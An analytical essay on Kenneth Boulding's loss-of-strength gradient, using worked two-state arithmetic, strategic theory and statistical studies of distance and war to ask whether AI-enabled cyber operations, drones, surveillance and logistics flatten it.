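# Does AI flatten the loss-of-strength gradient? Military power, distance and artificial intelligence

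## The loss-of-strength gradient and how AI could change it

The loss-of-strength gradient is the rate at which the military strength a state can apply falls as distance from its home or base grows. The economist Kenneth Boulding introduced the idea in *Conflict and Defense* (1962), which treated rival states much as economists treat competing firms. An army far from home uses part of its strength to transport its food, fuel and ammunition and to guard the roads or sea lanes they travel on. Boulding summarized the idea as "the further, the weaker" (quoted in Pickering 2012, *Proximity, maps and conflict*). Researchers still use the gradient, and *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that debates about relative power and conflict go wrong when they leave it out.

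Artificial intelligence could change the gradient because software can now do some of the work that distance makes hard. It can steer a weapon at the end of a long flight, sort satellite images of a place no analyst has visited, look for a way into a foreign computer network, or plan a supply run. If AI helps armed forces most when they operate far from home, strong states could coerce distant countries more easily, and weak states would lose some of the protection that distance gives them. If AI makes armed forces stronger everywhere, or helps defenders just as much, these effects don't necessarily follow.

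### Two states on a line

Boulding placed two states, A and B, at two points on a line. The height of a bar above each point shows the state's home strength, which is the strength it can apply at its own base. A line slopes down from the top of each bar towards the other state, showing how that strength falls with distance. Demarest, Welch and Bartles (2016), in *Risk Distance*, highlight the point where the two lines cross. The states can apply equal strength there, even if one is stronger overall, and each state is the stronger on its own side of that point. Adamson and Kimbrough (2018), in *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict*, interpret the crossing as the border between two territories.

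In its simplest form the gradient is a straight line:

S(d) = H − s·d

Here S(d) is the strength a state can apply at distance d, H is its home strength, and s is the gradient, the strength the state loses per unit of distance. Strength cannot fall below zero, so the state's reach ends at d = H/s.

Now give A the home strength H and the gradient s, give B the home strength K and the gradient t, and put them a distance D apart. At a point x from A, B is operating at a distance D − x from its own home. The two are equal where

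H − s·x = K − t·(D − x)

and solving for x gives

x = (H − K + t·D) / (s + t)

Suppose A has a home strength of 100 and B has 60, they are 10,000 km apart, and each loses 8 units per 1,000 km. Then x = (100 − 60 + 80) / 16 = 7.5, so the point of equality is 7,500 km from A, where each side can apply 40 units. At B's home, A can apply only 20 units against B's 60. B is therefore what Boulding called "unconditionally viable", a state that no rival can outmatch at home.

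Halving A's gradient to 4 moves the point of equality to B's home, but so does raising A's home strength to 140 while its gradient stays at 8. An observer who saw only that A could now match B at B's home could not tell which change had happened, so longer reach alone does not prove that the gradient has flattened.

Other changes shift the crossing too, and some of them shift it in ways that are easy to get wrong:

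| Change | A's home strength | A's loss per 1,000 km | B's home strength | B's loss per 1,000 km | Point of equality, km from A | A's strength at B's home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 8 | 60 | 8 | 7,500 | 20 |
| A's gradient halves | 100 | 4 | 60 | 8 | 10,000 | 60 |
| A's home strength rises | 140 | 8 | 60 | 8 | 10,000 | 60 |
| Both gradients halve | 100 | 4 | 60 | 4 | 10,000 | 60 |
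| Both gain 40 units at home | 140 | 8 | 100 | 8 | 7,500 | 60 |
| A's gradient halves, B gains 40 at home | 100 | 4 | 100 | 8 | 6,667 | 60 |
| A keeps half its force at a base 8,000 km out | 50 + 50 | 8 | 60 | 8 | 8,375 | 34 |

When both gradients halve, B, the weaker state, loses all the ground between the two states, because A's strength at B's home rises while B's stays the same. But B's reach doubles from 7,500 to 15,000 km, so it can now bring 20 units to bear at A's home, up from none. Lower gradients for everyone favour the bigger state in a contest over the ground between, and also expose it to harm that was previously out of range.

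The row in which A's gradient halves while B gains strength at home matters most for AI. A loses strength over distance half as fast, but still ends up with less ground than it started with. This could happen if the technology that carries A's weapons further also improves B's access denial, which is the use of missiles, drones, mines and sensors to make it dangerous for an outside force to enter or operate in an area.

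The last row shows why states pay for forward bases, which are bases near the theatre of operations from which strength starts to decline anew. A's total strength and its rate of decline are unchanged, yet it gains 875 km. To get the same result from home, it would need 114 units instead of 100. As Demarest and colleagues read him, Boulding thought it more sensible for the United States to station forces in Europe than to add to its total force, especially nuclear missiles, because a modest Soviet increase could cancel a large American one.

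The arithmetic slightly overstates the advantage of bases, because it assumes that the 50 units arrive intact and cost nothing extra to keep there. In a 2018 essay on logistics, the Australian Army officer David Beaumont describes a trade-off between placing troops forward, where they are easier to sustain, and paying for an expeditionary force that a state can move and supply over long distances.

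### What would count as flattening

AI flattens the gradient when it adds more strength far from base than close to it. In the example, halving A's gradient adds nothing at home and 40 units at 10,000 km, while raising A's home strength adds 40 units at both. If A instead becomes 40 per cent stronger at every distance, it gains 40 units at home and only 8 at 10,000 km. The point of equality then moves out from 7,500 km to about 8,300, but A's strength still runs out at 12,500 km, and A loses 11.2 units per 1,000 km instead of 8.

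The evidence therefore has to compare strength at short and long distances, both with and without AI. One spectacular long-range strike supplies only one of those four measurements. In practice nobody measures "strength" directly (Boulding himself later called the task "virtually impossible"), and the usable stand-in is the cost of producing the same effect at 1,000 km and at 5,000 km. The test is then whether AI has narrowed the gap between those costs.

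The starting point for the measurement matters as much as its length. Pickering gives the example of the United States and Mexico, whose capitals lie about 3,000 km apart although the countries share a long land border. A drone that takes off from a ship or an ally's airfield should be credited only with the distance from there. Measuring from the capital would mistake the advantage of a forward base for a technological breakthrough. Distance also has to be measured in kilometres rather than transport costs. In "War Without Pain, and Other Models" (1963), a review of Boulding's book, the strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out that if distance is measured in transport costs, the gradient disappears into the distances themselves. "The gradient has flattened" and "the world has shrunk" then describe the same change in different units, and making both claims counts it twice.

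A lower fixed cost of entering a fight can also look like a flatter gradient. Adamson and Kimbrough separate this fixed cost from the cost that rises with distance, and they ran a laboratory experiment that shows how the fixed cost alone can affect entry into distant fights. Two players sat at opposite ends of a row of five battlefields, each holding a prize of the same value. A unit of effort cost a player 3 at the home end and 3 more with every step, up to 15 at the opponent's end. They kept this gradient constant and varied only the flat fee for entering a battlefield, which was either 350 or 10. Among the 72 players who had full information and met a new opponent each round, the entry rate at the most distant battlefield was roughly 43 per cent with the high fee and 77 per cent with the low one. Cheap drones could have the same effect, making it worthwhile to enter fights in more distant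 places even if each kilometre costs as much as before.

Finally, a flatter gradient for the attacker does not necessarily make coercion easier. The table includes a case where the attacker's gradient flattens but the attacker is worse off. Even if AI flattens A's gradient, A's ability to coerce B also depends on what B does with the same tools.

### Coercion, information and interest

Coercion is the use or threat of harm to make another party act or refrain from acting. Schelling called a threat meant to make someone act "compellent" and one meant to make someone refrain "deterrent". Boulding's model represents neither separately. It gives the strength each side can apply at each point, and predicting behaviour from that strength requires an extra assumption. Buhaug (2010), in *Dude, Where's My Conflict?*, states the assumption that battles should occur where the two sides' projected powers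 are comparable, and that the defender should give in without a fight where the attacker's projected power exceeds its own.

Defenders do not always give in to threats. In *Perspectives on Violence*, Boulding listed four responses to a threat: compliance, defiance, flight and counter-threat. Only compliance gives the threatener what it wanted. Schelling's review recalls a Swiss force that attacked an invading French army fifteen times its size in 1444. The Swiss killed twice their own number before the French destroyed them, and the French commander judged his losses too heavy and went home. Boulding's diagram would have assigned that ground to the French. Schelling thought that Boulding might have been able to analyse intimidation, limited war and surrender if he had written down what each side stood to gain and lose. He also noted that the model contains no uncertainty. In the model, an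 army that overreaches stops at a stable frontier, whereas Clausewitz had warned that an offensive that loses momentum on enemy soil tends to end in a reversal.

How much each side knows and cares can vary with distance. Patrick Hulme and Erik Gartzke, political scientists at the University of California, San Diego, describe a gradient for each in 19FortyFive's *The U.S. Military's Real Foe* (2021), a popular companion to their statistical work on American wars. The loss-of-information gradient is the fall in a state's knowledge and understanding of a place as distance grows. The loss-of-interest gradient is the fall in a state's willingness to make sacrifices over a place as distance grows.

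Hulme and Gartzke illustrate the interest gradient with Vietnam, where the United States could deploy a superpower's forces but struggled to persuade its public that a little-known country was worth the casualties. They illustrate the information gradient with Korea. In 1950 North Korea misjudged whether the United States would defend the South, and American commanders then missed the signs that China would enter the war if they pushed north. Taiwan combines all three gradients. It lies about 100 miles from mainland China and more than 7,000 from the United States. An American admiral they cite judged China's forces far inferior overall but roughly equal close to China's shores, which nearly matches Boulding's crossing point. Beijing's stake in the island is clearer than Washington's, and the United States at the time deliberately left its intentions ambiguous.

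Of the three, interest is the most loosely tied to distance: stakes tend to fall as distance grows, but they need not. Demarest and colleagues observe that a government may run almost any risk in a distant place if the reward looks large enough. They also count neighboring Canada among the countries where the United States would find it hardest, for moral reasons, to send troops uninvited. A change in the interest gradient is therefore hard to attribute to technology, because stakes differ from one dispute to the next and can outweigh the effect of distance.

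### Four routes for AI

**Cyber operations.** A command sent over the internet reaches a computer 10,000 km away almost as quickly as one in the next street, so cyber operations never had much of a strength gradient to flatten. AI that finds software flaws faster makes a state's hackers better against near and far targets alike, which raises its home strength. Two other effects could count as flattening.

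One way AI could flatten the gradient is by making information about distant targets easier to get. Disabling a power station through its control system takes knowledge of the equipment, the operators' habits and often their language, which is harder to get for an unfamiliar country. If AI removed that difficulty, the time needed to prepare an attack on a distant, little-known network would fall towards the time needed for a familiar one, which observers could check.

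AI could also change the gradient by changing the mix of forces. Suppose A moves a quarter of its 100 units into cyber operations that lose nothing with distance, while the remaining 75 units still lose 8 per cent of their home value per 1,000 km. A's overall gradient drops from 8 to 6, and the point of equality moves from 7,500 to about 8,600 km. This calculation holds only if a unit of cyber strength can do the work of a unit of ships or troops. Evidence of that would be a distant government giving way to a cyber operation where it would previously have taken nearby forces to move it. Pre-positioning, which here means gaining access to a network before using it, complicates the calculation because access that took months to plant is more like a forward base than a long-range capability.

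**Drones** act on the strength gradient most directly. AI does little to change how far an aircraft can fly, which depends on fuel, weight and engine, but it can change what happens at the far end. Boulding thought that longer range made it harder to aim a projectile and to know whether it had hit. Schelling, who quoted the remark, doubted that distance was the cause: in 1914 the German headquarters lost touch with its own armies on the Marne, and a lieutenant colonel sent to the front gave the order to retreat. Still, the radio link to a one-way attack drone, an uncrewed aircraft that destroys itself on hitting its target, tends to become harder to maintain as range increases. Onboard image recognition can now provide terminal guidance, which is steering in the last part of the flight, without that link.

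If that flattens the gradient, the number of drones needed per target hit should rise less steeply with distance than it did before. The comparison has to use the same launch site and comparable defences, and count the warhead weight given up for fuel. Longer range alone would not show that the gradient is flatter. Drones may also affect the interest gradient, since a government that risks no pilots can keep up a distant campaign with less opposition at home. If so, distant campaigns should last longer relative to near ones when fought with drones than they did when fought with crewed aircraft over similar stakes.

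**Surveillance.** The relevant gradient here is the information gradient, and AI affects its two parts, collection and interpretation, differently. Satellites already collect images of remote places about as easily as of near ones, but what they collect from remote places is still harder to interpret. Hulme and Gartzke list American failures that came despite unrivalled intelligence collection: nearly a decade to find Osama bin Laden, the mistaken belief that Saddam Hussein was pursuing weapons of mass destruction, and poor forecasts of North Korea's missile progress. AI that translates intercepts and sorts images would flatten the information gradient if it brought the error rate and delay for distant, unfamiliar places closer to those for well-known ones, but a larger volume of processed images would not be evidence of this.

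Better surveillance can also steepen the loss-of-strength gradient, because it helps a defender find an approaching fleet. Hulme and Gartzke count satellite surveillance among the technologies that have recently made it harder to project power against a well-equipped opponent. Image-recognition software could thus add to what A knows about B's coast and, if B also uses it, reduce what A can safely send there.

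**Logistics.** Supply is the closest of the four to what Boulding meant, since he treated usable strength as a function of the cost of transporting it. Demarest and colleagues repeat office talk, with apologies for having no written source, that an American soldier's lunch in Arghandab, in southern Afghanistan, might cost $130. By rumour, some $20 of that went to the Taliban on the road up from Karachi, and a Taliban fighter's lunch may have cost only $10. Whatever the true figures, the example illustrates the gradient, because the expense comes from transporting ordinary food and the enemy's supplies travel a shorter distance.

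Beaumont names the inputs that decide how much strength a force keeps over distance, including transport capacity, efficient delivery, the amount the force consumes and what it can buy locally. AI could plausibly help with delivery and consumption, by planning loads and routes and by predicting which parts will fail, but it does little to increase the number of ships. Even modest savings on the journey itself would matter. Cutting A's loss per 1,000 km by a tenth, from 8 units to 7.2, moves the point of equality in the example about 400 km towards B. Savings in depots and workshops at home also free up resources, but they raise home strength rather than reduce the loss over distance. The figure to watch is the cost of delivering a tonne of supplies to a unit in the field at 1,000 km and at 10,000 km, including losses to enemy attack. Leaving out those losses would hide the effect of missiles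 and drones the defender has acquired in the meantime.

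## Arguments from strategic theory about technology and distance

Boulding was among the first to argue that his own gradient was becoming outdated. In *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century* (1964), he described a "military revolution" in which moving armed forces had become much cheaper and there had been "an enormous increase in the range of the deadly projectile". Both changes reduce the strength a state loses per kilometre. If they continued long enough, the lines in his diagram would become nearly level and distance would stop protecting anyone.

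Strategists have disputed this ever since, disagreeing mainly about who gets a new technology and how soon. Much of the current argument about AI repeats positions they took before anyone flew AI-guided drones.

### Cheaper transport and longer range

The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1968), in *Strength, Interest and New Technologies*, quantified the transport half of Boulding's claim. He disputed the view, which he attributed to the diplomat George Kennan, that a country's power falls in proportion to distance. Wohlstetter drew on studies of supply in several places where the United States had fought or might fight. On the border between Thailand and Laos, he reported, the United States could deliver four times as much from 8,500 miles away as China could from 450. Fighting the Korean War another 2,000 miles from America would have added less than 0.3 per cent to its annual cost,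 or under a tenth of a per cent per 1,000 km.

Wohlstetter placed the bottlenecks inside the theatre, in harbours, roads, railways and difficult terrain. He compared the problem to a long-distance telephone call, where much of the cost comes from the local lines and switching at either end. If he was right, strength barely falls across the ocean and then drops steeply near the fighting, so the gradient is not a straight line. AI that plans ocean shipping would then improve the part of the journey where little strength is lost, while AI that clears a congested port or steers a weapon in its last minutes would act where most of the loss occurs.

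His figures measure capacity and cost but leave out time and enemy action. A ship making 25 knots covers about 690 miles a day, so a force 8,500 miles away needs about 12 days at sea, however little the fuel costs. No enemy was sinking American supply ships on their way to Korea.

Recent writing on drones addresses the other half of Boulding's claim, the longer range of projectiles. *Drone Disruption* (2026), an editorial from the Air & Space Forces Association, argues that cheap, accurate, long-range weapons let states without a strong air force hit targets that distance used to protect. It attributes the change to commercial satellite imagery, satellite navigation and AI, which together let almost anyone find and target a fixed base. This argument implies a flatter gradient for poorer states in particular, and assumes that many of them adopt the technology quickly and that cheap defences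 take longer to arrive.

Other evidence in this debate concerns price and has little to do with distance. Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, quotes the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, who thinks an era of "precise mass" has begun, in which armies use huge numbers of uncrewed systems. Wirtz also cites a calculation by Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that ten drones at $500 each can immobilize a $10 million tank. But drones of this kind are short-range weapons, and the calculation would bear on the gradient only if a similar cost ratio held at 1,000 km.

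Wohlstetter also doubted that cheaper technology would make states more equal. Better satellites and data processing made worldwide intelligence gathering possible for the first time, but on a scale that only the largest powers could afford. A poor state may now be able to buy a drone that flies 1,000 km but may still depend on others to find the target.

### A decisive lead in AI

In a more extreme version of the argument, one state gains such a large lead in AI that distance hardly matters. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe two levels of advantage that a breakthrough could bring. Under "subnuclear dominance", a state could project power widely and subdue its rivals while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Under a "strategic monopoly", the leading state could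 also defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the general view the "dominance doctrine". In this doctrine, AI becomes able to do most AI research, so a small lead compounds until nobody can catch up. The leader uses that lead to build new weapons and automated factories, then uses them, or threatens to, before its rivals can counter them. The doctrine also assumes that the leader keeps control of its AI, which many people who expect equally rapid progress doubt.

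A state could dominate a distant rival without a flatter gradient if its home strength grew enough. In the two-state example, A began with a home strength of 100, lost 8 units per 1,000 km and faced a rival, B, of strength 60 at a distance of 10,000 km. With the same gradient, A would need a home strength of 260 to apply three times B's strength at B's home. The claim about dominance is therefore mostly about home strength, although some of the imagined weapons, such as the cyberweapon, would also lose little over distance.

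The doctrine assumes that only one state adopts the most powerful AI in time to matter. Amadori and colleagues cite the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive. The hardest step to believe is that a state could go from software to control of a distant country in that time, because it would have to build weapons and transport most of them. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would build them very quickly. The dominance argument is strongest for attacks made purely through computer networks, which would avoid both problems.

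Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that rivals would have good reason to stop the leader early, and could sabotage its AI projects through anything from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. A flatter gradient works against the leading state in this case, because data centres can't move and every improvement in rivals' long-range strike capabilities puts the source of the leader's advantage at greater risk.

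### Rivals get the same tools

Kieran Webb answered Boulding in a 2007 article, *The Continued Importance of Geographic Distance and Boulding's Loss of Strength Gradient*. By then President George W. Bush had also suggested that proximity mattered less in war, and the idea was serving as a reason to bring American forces home from bases abroad. Webb thought any relief from distance would be temporary, because rivals copy or counter whatever makes a distant campaign easier. Great powers also decline, and may then lose the means to overcome distance. Webb added that aircraft had not replaced ships. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, about 85 per cent of the dry cargo sent to the theatre went by sea.

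The strategist Colin Gray raised similar doubts in 1996 about the "revolution in military affairs", the idea that precision weapons and information technology had transformed war. As Wirtz recounts, Gray expected opponents to adapt to a method because it had succeeded. He expected copying to be especially fast because so much of the technology came from commercial firms, which is also true of AI. An army that relies on superior information is also more vulnerable to interruptions in the flow of data.

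The two-state example shows what competition does to the point of equality. Halving A's gradient from 8 to 4 moved that point all the way to B's home. Now suppose B uses the same technology to raise its home strength from 60 to 80:

x = (100 − 80 + 80) / (4 + 8) = 8.33

The point of equality moves back to about 8,300 km from A, and B has 80 units at home against A's 60. B has recovered two-thirds of the ground it lost. It would need a home strength of 90 to recover all of it.

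A flatter gradient also increases the distance that each extra unit of home strength moves the point of equality. That distance is 1/(s + t), where s and t are the two gradients. It was 62.5 km when both gradients were 8, and it rises to about 83 km when A's falls to 4. B's 20 extra units would have gained 1,250 km before A's improvement and gain about 1,670 km after it, so the technology that extends A's reach also makes B's spending on home strength more effective.

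Demarest and colleagues also suggest that B could gain ground even if A had added more strength than B. This is impossible if AI doesn't change how many units of strength each side loses per kilometre, because a unit added to either side then moves the point of equality equally far. It is possible if AI raises each side's strength by a fixed percentage at every distance. If both sides improve by 40 per cent, A gains 40 units at home and B gains 24, but the point of equality stays at 7,500 km. If B improves by 50 per cent while A still improves by 40, B gains 30 units at home, which is fewer than A, but extends its reach by about 170 km.

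Webb's argument is persuasive about the long run, but a temporary advantage can last long enough to win a war or force a concession. People who expect a decisive AI lead could accept Webb's account of earlier technologies and still argue that AI leaves rivals no time to catch up. Whether they are right depends on how fast AI spreads and how long a state takes to turn good AI into working forces, which neither side can establish from the history of railways or aircraft.

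### Physical and strategic distance

Webb expected the defender to catch up, but Patrick Porter, a British-based scholar of strategy, argued in *It's Time to Abandon the Global Village Myth* (2014) that the defender had often gained more than the attacker from the start. Porter distinguished physical space from strategic space. Technology can reduce travel time without making it easier to project power across the same stretch of water. He used strategic distance to measure the difficulty of projecting power, and he thought this distance was growing.

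Porter's main example was East Asia. Better surveillance makes a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor harder to carry out, and long-range anti-ship missiles make it more dangerous to approach a hostile coast. He expected these technologies to make it harder both for the United States to intervene against China and for China to expand. His argument assumes that threatened states adopt sensors and missiles at least as fast as their attackers adopt countermeasures.

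Dependence on forward bases makes the problem worse. In Porter's view, modern navies need so much resupply and maintenance that nearby bases matter more than they used to. Chinese ballistic missiles put the American bases in Japan at risk, and if the United States had to operate from thousands of miles further east, its forces would have less staying power. *Tim Marshall on how geography still matters in modern wars* (2025) describes the same effect on land. As accurate missiles reach further, armies move their main supply depots further back. The trip to the front becomes longer and more dangerous, so the front is further away in Porter's sense even though it hasn't moved.

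Porter developed the argument in his book *The Global Village Myth* (2015). In a summary for his British publisher, Hurst Publishers, he explains that he picked cases that ought to support the belief in a shrinking world: al-Qaeda's global network, invasion from the sea, and the new tools of drones and cyberwar. He concluded that the belief did not hold in any of them.

The invasion case is the Taiwan Strait, which John Barnhill summarizes in his *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review, *The Global Village Myth*. China has never tried to invade Taiwan, although on a map the island looks close enough for landing craft to cross under air cover at short notice. Porter argues that the strait is very wide strategically, despite being narrow in kilometres, because Taiwan can concentrate a sophisticated defence on a short stretch of water. Barnhill adds the Battle of Britain as a similar case.

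The Taiwan case shows that a short distance does not guarantee an easy invasion. It is weaker evidence that technology has made the strait harder to cross, since China may have held back because it feared American intervention or preferred to wait. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) counts distance among the things that favour defence and notes that states with a common border have been much more likely to fight each other. That pattern also calls for caution, because neighbours have more to fight over as well as less distance to cross.

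Porter pointed out that the al-Qaeda pilots of 11 September 2001 worked from places such as flight schools in Arizona and meeting houses in Berlin, rather than striking the United States from Afghanistan. He described these places as forward operating bases that the authorities soon closed. His point also applies to two celebrated drone attacks of 2025. Wirtz notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to destroy bombers and that Israeli special forces launched drones from inside Iran, and he credits daring and ingenuity more than the drones themselves. Both attacks got around the distance by pre-positioning the drones, so neither is evidence that drones had flattened the gradient.

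Porter was sceptical about drones even in the American campaign against al-Qaeda, where they seemed to work best. He accepted that they had devastated the group's ranks, but they also killed innocent people, which supported jihadist propaganda about a remote and amoral enemy. The drones could therefore reach their targets without achieving the campaign's political aim. The campaign was also unusually easy militarily, since the drones faced little air defence and flew mostly from airfields in the region.

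Porter applied a similar argument to cyberwar. He wrote that a crippling surprise attack through computer networks is hard to execute because defences keep improving, and compared the attempt to a commando raid on a stronger enemy's territory. This is almost the opposite of the cyberweapon that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine. Porter's argument holds only if defenders find and repair weaknesses at least as fast as attackers exploit them. AI speeds up both, so his conclusion now depends on which it speeds up more, and that cannot be inferred from a general rule about defence.

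### How far access denial reaches

Analysts have disagreed about how far sensors and missiles could widen the space an attacker must cross. Many feared that China would eventually be able to shut American forces out of parts of the Western Pacific, and some thought the closed area could stretch as far as 3,000 km from China. Biddle and Oelrich (2016), in *Can the United States Command the Commons in East Asia?*, considered the technology China and the United States might have by 2040, assuming that each keeps adapting and neither can outspend the other. In the full version of their study, they concluded that either country would find it especially difficult to extend access denial more than about 400–600 km from a friendly coast.

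Biddle and Oelrich start from the fact that a defender has to find a ship before a missile can hit it. Ships move, so the defender has to track them continuously, including at night and in bad weather, and doing this over a large area requires radar. Radar needs a clear line to its target, so the Earth's curvature limits its range. The usual rule of thumb is that a radar at a height of h metres can cover the sea surface out to about 4.1 × √h kilometres. That gives 410 km for an aircraft at 10,000 metres and 580 km at 20,000 metres, close to the range that Biddle and Oelrich give.

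The radar aircraft has to stay where missiles on friendly land can protect it, because its radar reveals its position whenever it transmits. Those missiles are much harder to find, since their launchers can hide among hills, trees and ordinary lorries, while a ship or an aircraft stands out against an almost empty background. So access denial has its own gradient, with the defender strongest near its own land and weakening fairly steeply with distance from it.

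They predicted a patchwork of control. The United States would control the area around its allies' territory and China the area over its mainland, while neither could move ships or aircraft freely across much of the South and East China Seas. Japan, South Korea and the Philippines would lie mostly or entirely beyond China's reach. This partly supports Porter, because the defender does gain, but it also limits how much of the Pacific those gains can cover.

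Suppose that, in the two-state example, A has its flatter gradient of 4, B's home strength is still 60, and B's missiles create such a zone, reducing A's strength by a further 40 units within 500 km of B's home. A is the stronger side everywhere up to the edge of the zone, where it has 62 units against B's 56. Just inside the zone A has 22, and at B's home it has 20, the same as before its gradient flattened. The flatter gradient therefore extends A's advantage across nearly the whole ocean, but not to B's coast.

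The defender also has a cost advantage. Forsberg, the arms-control researcher, argued that since 1970 defensive missiles, rockets and guns had become able to destroy aircraft, ships and tanks that cost at least a hundred times as much. Biddle argued in a podcast interview, Merighi's *Sea Control 130*, that between two economies of similar size, the side with the cheaper method wins a long arms race, and that building access-denial defences is cheaper than destroying them. A rich state facing a poor one might still be able to afford the more expensive method.

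Biddle also named an exception to the 400–600 km limit. Radar satellites can observe any ocean, and with enough of them China could threaten every American ally in the region. He expected the limit to hold because destroying satellites costs far less than replacing them, but it holds only if the United States is able and willing to destroy China's. Biddle and Oelrich also expected better sensors to help the side hunting ships more than the side hunting launchers on land. AI could change that if it became good at distinguishing launchers from lorries, or it could extend the defender's zone if it could track ships reliably without a vulnerable radar aircraft.

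### Where Porter's case is weakest

Porter asked whether a state can project power affordably, and his best cases involve entering defended territory and staying there. Coercion often requires neither. Biddle and Oelrich agree with him that technology makes an invasion of Taiwan prohibitively expensive, but they point out that China could use the same missiles and sensors to stop merchant ships from reaching the island. A strait that is too wide to invade across may therefore still be narrow enough to blockade. For blockades in general, Biddle and Oelrich calculate that sinking 100 modern container ships with all hands would kill fewer than 2,000 people, while a complete blockade could cost a country like South Korea more than half of its economic output.

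Boulding's claim has held up best for fixed targets, which Biddle and Oelrich treat differently from moving ones. A power station has known coordinates and stays put however long the weapon's flight, so nobody has to track it by radar and the 400–600 km limit doesn't apply. They noted in 2016 that China already had missiles that could carry a 600 kg payload more than 1,400 km from a mobile launcher, and they expected the net cost of hitting fixed targets to keep falling at ever longer ranges for any state that chose to buy the weapons.

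Cheap drones strengthen the objection because Porter's general claim was that projecting power affordably had become harder. He cited Israel's Iron Dome missile defence as a modern wall that gave a small country breathing space. The Air & Space Forces Association's editorial credits American and allied defences with stopping the great majority of Iranian missiles and drones in 2026, but adds that a few are enough to do serious damage and that costly interceptors are a poor trade against cheap weapons. An effective defence can therefore still be too expensive to sustain, which makes Porter's claim difficult to defend for strikes on fixed targets, whatever its merits for invasions.

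The same evidence supports some of his argument. He had warned that forward bases would be both more necessary and more exposed, and Iran's damage to American bases supports the claim about exposure. Those bases were also close to Iran. The editorial concedes that the Gulf is compact and that American installations there had long been within range of missiles and aircraft. It also says that American airpower still depends on bases and on permission to fly over other countries, and that Ukraine's drones had reached refineries and factories deep inside Russia but had not decided the war by July 2026.

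## Statistical studies of distance and war

Porter and his critics argued from cases they had picked. Political scientists have instead counted wars and disputes across nearly all the world's states to see how their frequency changes with distance. They find that states far apart fight much less often. It is harder to establish whether this is because strength fades with distance, which is the effect AI could change.

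### Turning miles into days of travel

The American political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita quantified the gradient, which Boulding had drawn without measuring, in *The War Trap* (1981), a book about which states start wars. According to *War – What is it Good For?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, he took a country's home strength to be its share of the world total on measures such as population, metal production, fuel consumption and military spending, then discounted that share for the distance between the country's centre of power and the nearest point of its opponent.

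The discount counts distance in days of travel:

adjusted strength = c^x, where x = log₁₀(m/v + 10 − e)

Here c is the state's share of world capabilities, m is the distance in miles, v is the number of miles a force can cover in a day, and e is the constant 2.718. Bueno de Mesquita set v at 250 miles a day up to 1918, 375 for 1919–1945 and 500 from 1946. Because c is a fraction, a larger exponent makes the result smaller. The exponent is 0.86 at home and passes 1 after about 2.7 days of travel.

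Under the formula, a state with 20 per cent of the world's capabilities has an adjusted strength of 0.25 at home. At 5,000 miles, this falls to 0.10 in 1900, when the journey takes 20 days, and to 0.14 in 1950, when it takes 10. The state therefore keeps 40 per cent of its home strength at that distance in 1900 and 55 per cent in 1950. A state with only 2 per cent of the world's capabilities keeps 23 per cent at the same distance in 1950, so weaker states also lose a larger share of their strength.

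If the larger state faces an opponent with 5 per cent of world capabilities, it can match that opponent on the opponent's soil from up to about 8,200 miles away under the pre-1919 speed. Under the post-1945 speed, the limit is about 16,500 miles, which is farther than the distance between any two places on Earth.

The flattening follows from the speeds Bueno de Mesquita chose, so it is not independent evidence that technology flattens the gradient. If an "AI era" were added with an assumed speed of 1,000 miles a day, the state in the example would keep 69 per cent of its strength at 5,000 miles. Technology also affects the discount only through speed, v, so software that helps a drone hit its target at the end of a long flight would not change it.

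Bueno de Mesquita used the adjusted strengths to estimate a state's chance P of winning, and from that its expected gain from war:

expected gain = P × (value of winning) + (1 − P) × (value of losing)

Distance lowers P until a war is no longer worth starting. According to Entropic Thoughts, 76 per cent of the states that started wars had a positive expected gain by this calculation, compared with 14 per cent of those that did not. This is impressive for such a simple theory, but it tests the whole theory, including Bueno de Mesquita's use of alliances to measure disagreement between states, so a different distance discount might have done as well.

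### How much less often distant states fight

A more direct approach is to estimate the slope from the data instead of using the formula. Pickering examined every pair of states in every year from 1946 to 2001, a total of 553,274 pair-years, 294 of which contained a war. He used logistic regressions, which estimate how the odds of an event change as another quantity rises.

His coefficient implies that the odds of war fall by about 27 per cent for every extra 1,000 km between the two states' nearest points. The yearly chance of war is roughly 1 in 470 for a pair that share a border, 1 in 2,200 for a pair 5,000 km apart and 1 in 10,400 at 10,000 km. The drop is only 18 per cent per 1,000 km when distance is measured between capitals.

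Pickering's main point was that researchers should choose a measure of distance to suit their theory, and he supplied ten. For Iran and Iraq, for example, one can measure between the nearest points of the two countries, between Tehran and Baghdad, from either capital to the other country's border, or between the farthest points, and one can also take averages. The choice makes a great difference. Pickering compared the chance of a militarized dispute, a category that runs from threats of force up to war, for pairs of states that are unusually close and pairs that are unusually far apart:

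| How distance is measured | Close pair (5th percentile), km | Distant pair (95th percentile), km | Close pair's chance of a dispute, as a multiple of the distant pair's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest points up to 950 km, capitals beyond that | 552 | 15,987 | 4.2 |
| Nearest points | 507 | 14,847 | 4.7 |
| Farthest points | 2,083 | 17,155 | 19.7 |
| Capital to capital | 1,297 | 15,987 | 23.8 |
| Average distance | 1,411 | 15,928 | 32.9 |

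The multiple ranges from 4 to 33 for the same disputes, depending on how distance is measured. This is probably partly because two states whose nearest points are 507 km apart are not neighbours, so the comparison leaves out the pairs that fight most. Two states with capitals 1,297 km apart may well share a border. A researcher who compared an older study using one measure with a newer study using another could mistake the difference in measures for a huge change in the gradient.

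None of the ten measures starts from a forward base. Pickering deliberately left out distant bases and most overseas possessions, because counting French Guiana as part of France would make France a neighbour of Brazil. But he also notes that American troops began moving to Korea from Japan the day after President Truman committed ground forces. A distance measured from the United States therefore includes an ocean crossing that those troops had made years earlier.

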